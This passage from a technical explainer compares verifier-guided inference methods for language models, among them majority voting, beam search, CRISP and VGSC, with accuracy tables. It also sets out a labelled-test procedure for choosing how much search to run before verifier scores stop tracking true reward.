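|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-n | 61% | 62% |
| Weighted vote | 60% | 62% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
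| Monte Carlo tree search | 71% | 57% |
| CRISP | 76% | 67% |

The weighted vote did no better than best-of-n here, so grouping alone probably doesn't explain CRISP's lead. Reusing good openings must account for much of it. Grouping helped more with a verifier that scored only finished answers, where the weighted vote beat best-of-n by 2 points with Qwen and 6 with Llama. But agreement didn't make up for a poor verifier, since CRISP with Llama and that verifier reached only 49%, 8 points below a plain majority vote.

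### Voting among guided solutions

Majority voting can't find an answer that the generator almost never writes. Beam search can, but its beam may fill up with near-copies. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (VGSC; Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) is meant to combine the benefits of both. It uses one model to estimate whether a step is correct and another to estimate whether the solution will reach a correct answer from there.

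1. Have the generator propose a next step.
2. Multiply the two estimates and raise the product to the power α.
3. Accept the step with that probability, or ask for another proposal.
4. After five rejections, pick one of the five at random, strongly favouring those with higher estimates.
5. Continue until the solution is complete, write five solutions independently in this way, and take a majority vote.

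A larger α means more trust in the verifier. The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model as the generator, 7-billion-parameter verifiers, and five sets of problems in maths, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search by step correctness, top score wins | 46.0% | 19,837 |
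| Beam search by step correctness, majority vote | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search by likely outcome, top score wins | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search by likely outcome, majority vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search did worse than a single sample when step-correctness scores both guided it and chose the final answer. Choosing the answer by a vote among the finished solutions raised accuracy by 11 points with almost no extra text, so the final selection caused much of the loss in accuracy. VGSC had the advantage of using two estimates, but giving beam search both raised its accuracy only to 53.6%, or 60.8% with a vote. All values of α from 5 to 20 beat every other method in the table.

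Fadeeva and colleagues then added random noise to the verifier's scores on 100 problems from each of three sets. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, but VGSC was comparatively stable, most clearly on science questions, where beam search lost much more. This test favours voting because random errors tend to push independent solutions towards different answers. If the verifier consistently overrated one line of reasoning, all five solutions could reach the same wrong answer, which would then win the vote.

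### When agreement misleads

Voting also fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong, and more samples then make the result worse. Suppose 30% of samples give the correct answer, 40% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. A majority vote of 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. Weighting each vote by a good verifier's score can reverse this. If correct solutions score 0.8 on average and the common wrong ones 0.5, the correct answer's weighted total is about 24 and the common wrong answer's is about 20.

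Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the samples aren't independent. Candidates in a genetic search descend from the same parents, and solutions in a beam search share their first steps, so ten matching answers may come from one mistake. In multiple-choice tests, different mistakes can lead to the same option by chance.

Counting repeated answers may not work for essays and pictures, because no two samples are the same. One could group them by similarity, but a learned measure of similarity would add its own errors. Computer programs are easier to group, because one can run them on the same test inputs and compare their outputs.

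### A procedure for practice

A labelled test for each algorithm is the most reliable way to find a stopping point.

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, and set some aside.
2. Run the algorithm on the rest at increasing amounts of search, doubling each time.
3. At each level, record the verifier score and the true reward of the answers returned.
4. Plot both against the amount of search, and look for the point where the verifier score keeps rising and the true reward doesn't.
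5. Continue for a few doublings past the first fall, in case there is a second, higher peak.
6. Choose the smallest amount of search whose true reward is close to the best, and check it on the prompts set aside.

A widening gap between the two curves isn't by itself a reason to stop. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the gap doubled between 10 and 1,000 samples while true quality kept rising. The check in step 6 matters because picking the best level also means choosing among noisy estimates. With 200 prompts and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, although running every level on the same prompts makes differences between levels easier to detect.

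The test needs fewer labels if each larger best-of-n sample includes the smaller one, because doubling the sample then changes the winner only half the time. Going from one sample to 256 by doubling takes about five labels per prompt, or about 1,000 for 200 prompts, whereas labelling every answer would take 51,200.

Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the generator or the verifier, since either change can affect which errors rank highest. They should also repeat it for each new kind of task. In Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, beam search guided by step correctness began to get worse at a width of about five on olympiad maths and about three on science questions, even though the generator and verifier were the same. Methods that sampled solutions and voted were steadier as the budget grew.

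A stopping point for best-of-n doesn't carry over to another algorithm, because the same number of verifier calls can lead to very different outputs. In the earlier one-number example, true reward peaks at *x* = 2. Best-of-n reaches this peak on average with about 29 calls, and the hill climber with eight. At 100 calls, best-of-n has reached 2.5 and lost little true reward, while the hill climber has reached 25, where the true reward is −131.

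A verifier score that works as a stopping point for best-of-n isn't reliable for hill climbing or crossover, which may return worse answers at the same score. HedgeTune can predict the result of best-of-n at any *n* from one labelled pool, because best-of-n only selects from the generator's ordinary answers. A search that edits or recombines answers can return ones outside that pool, so developers have to label the answers it returns.
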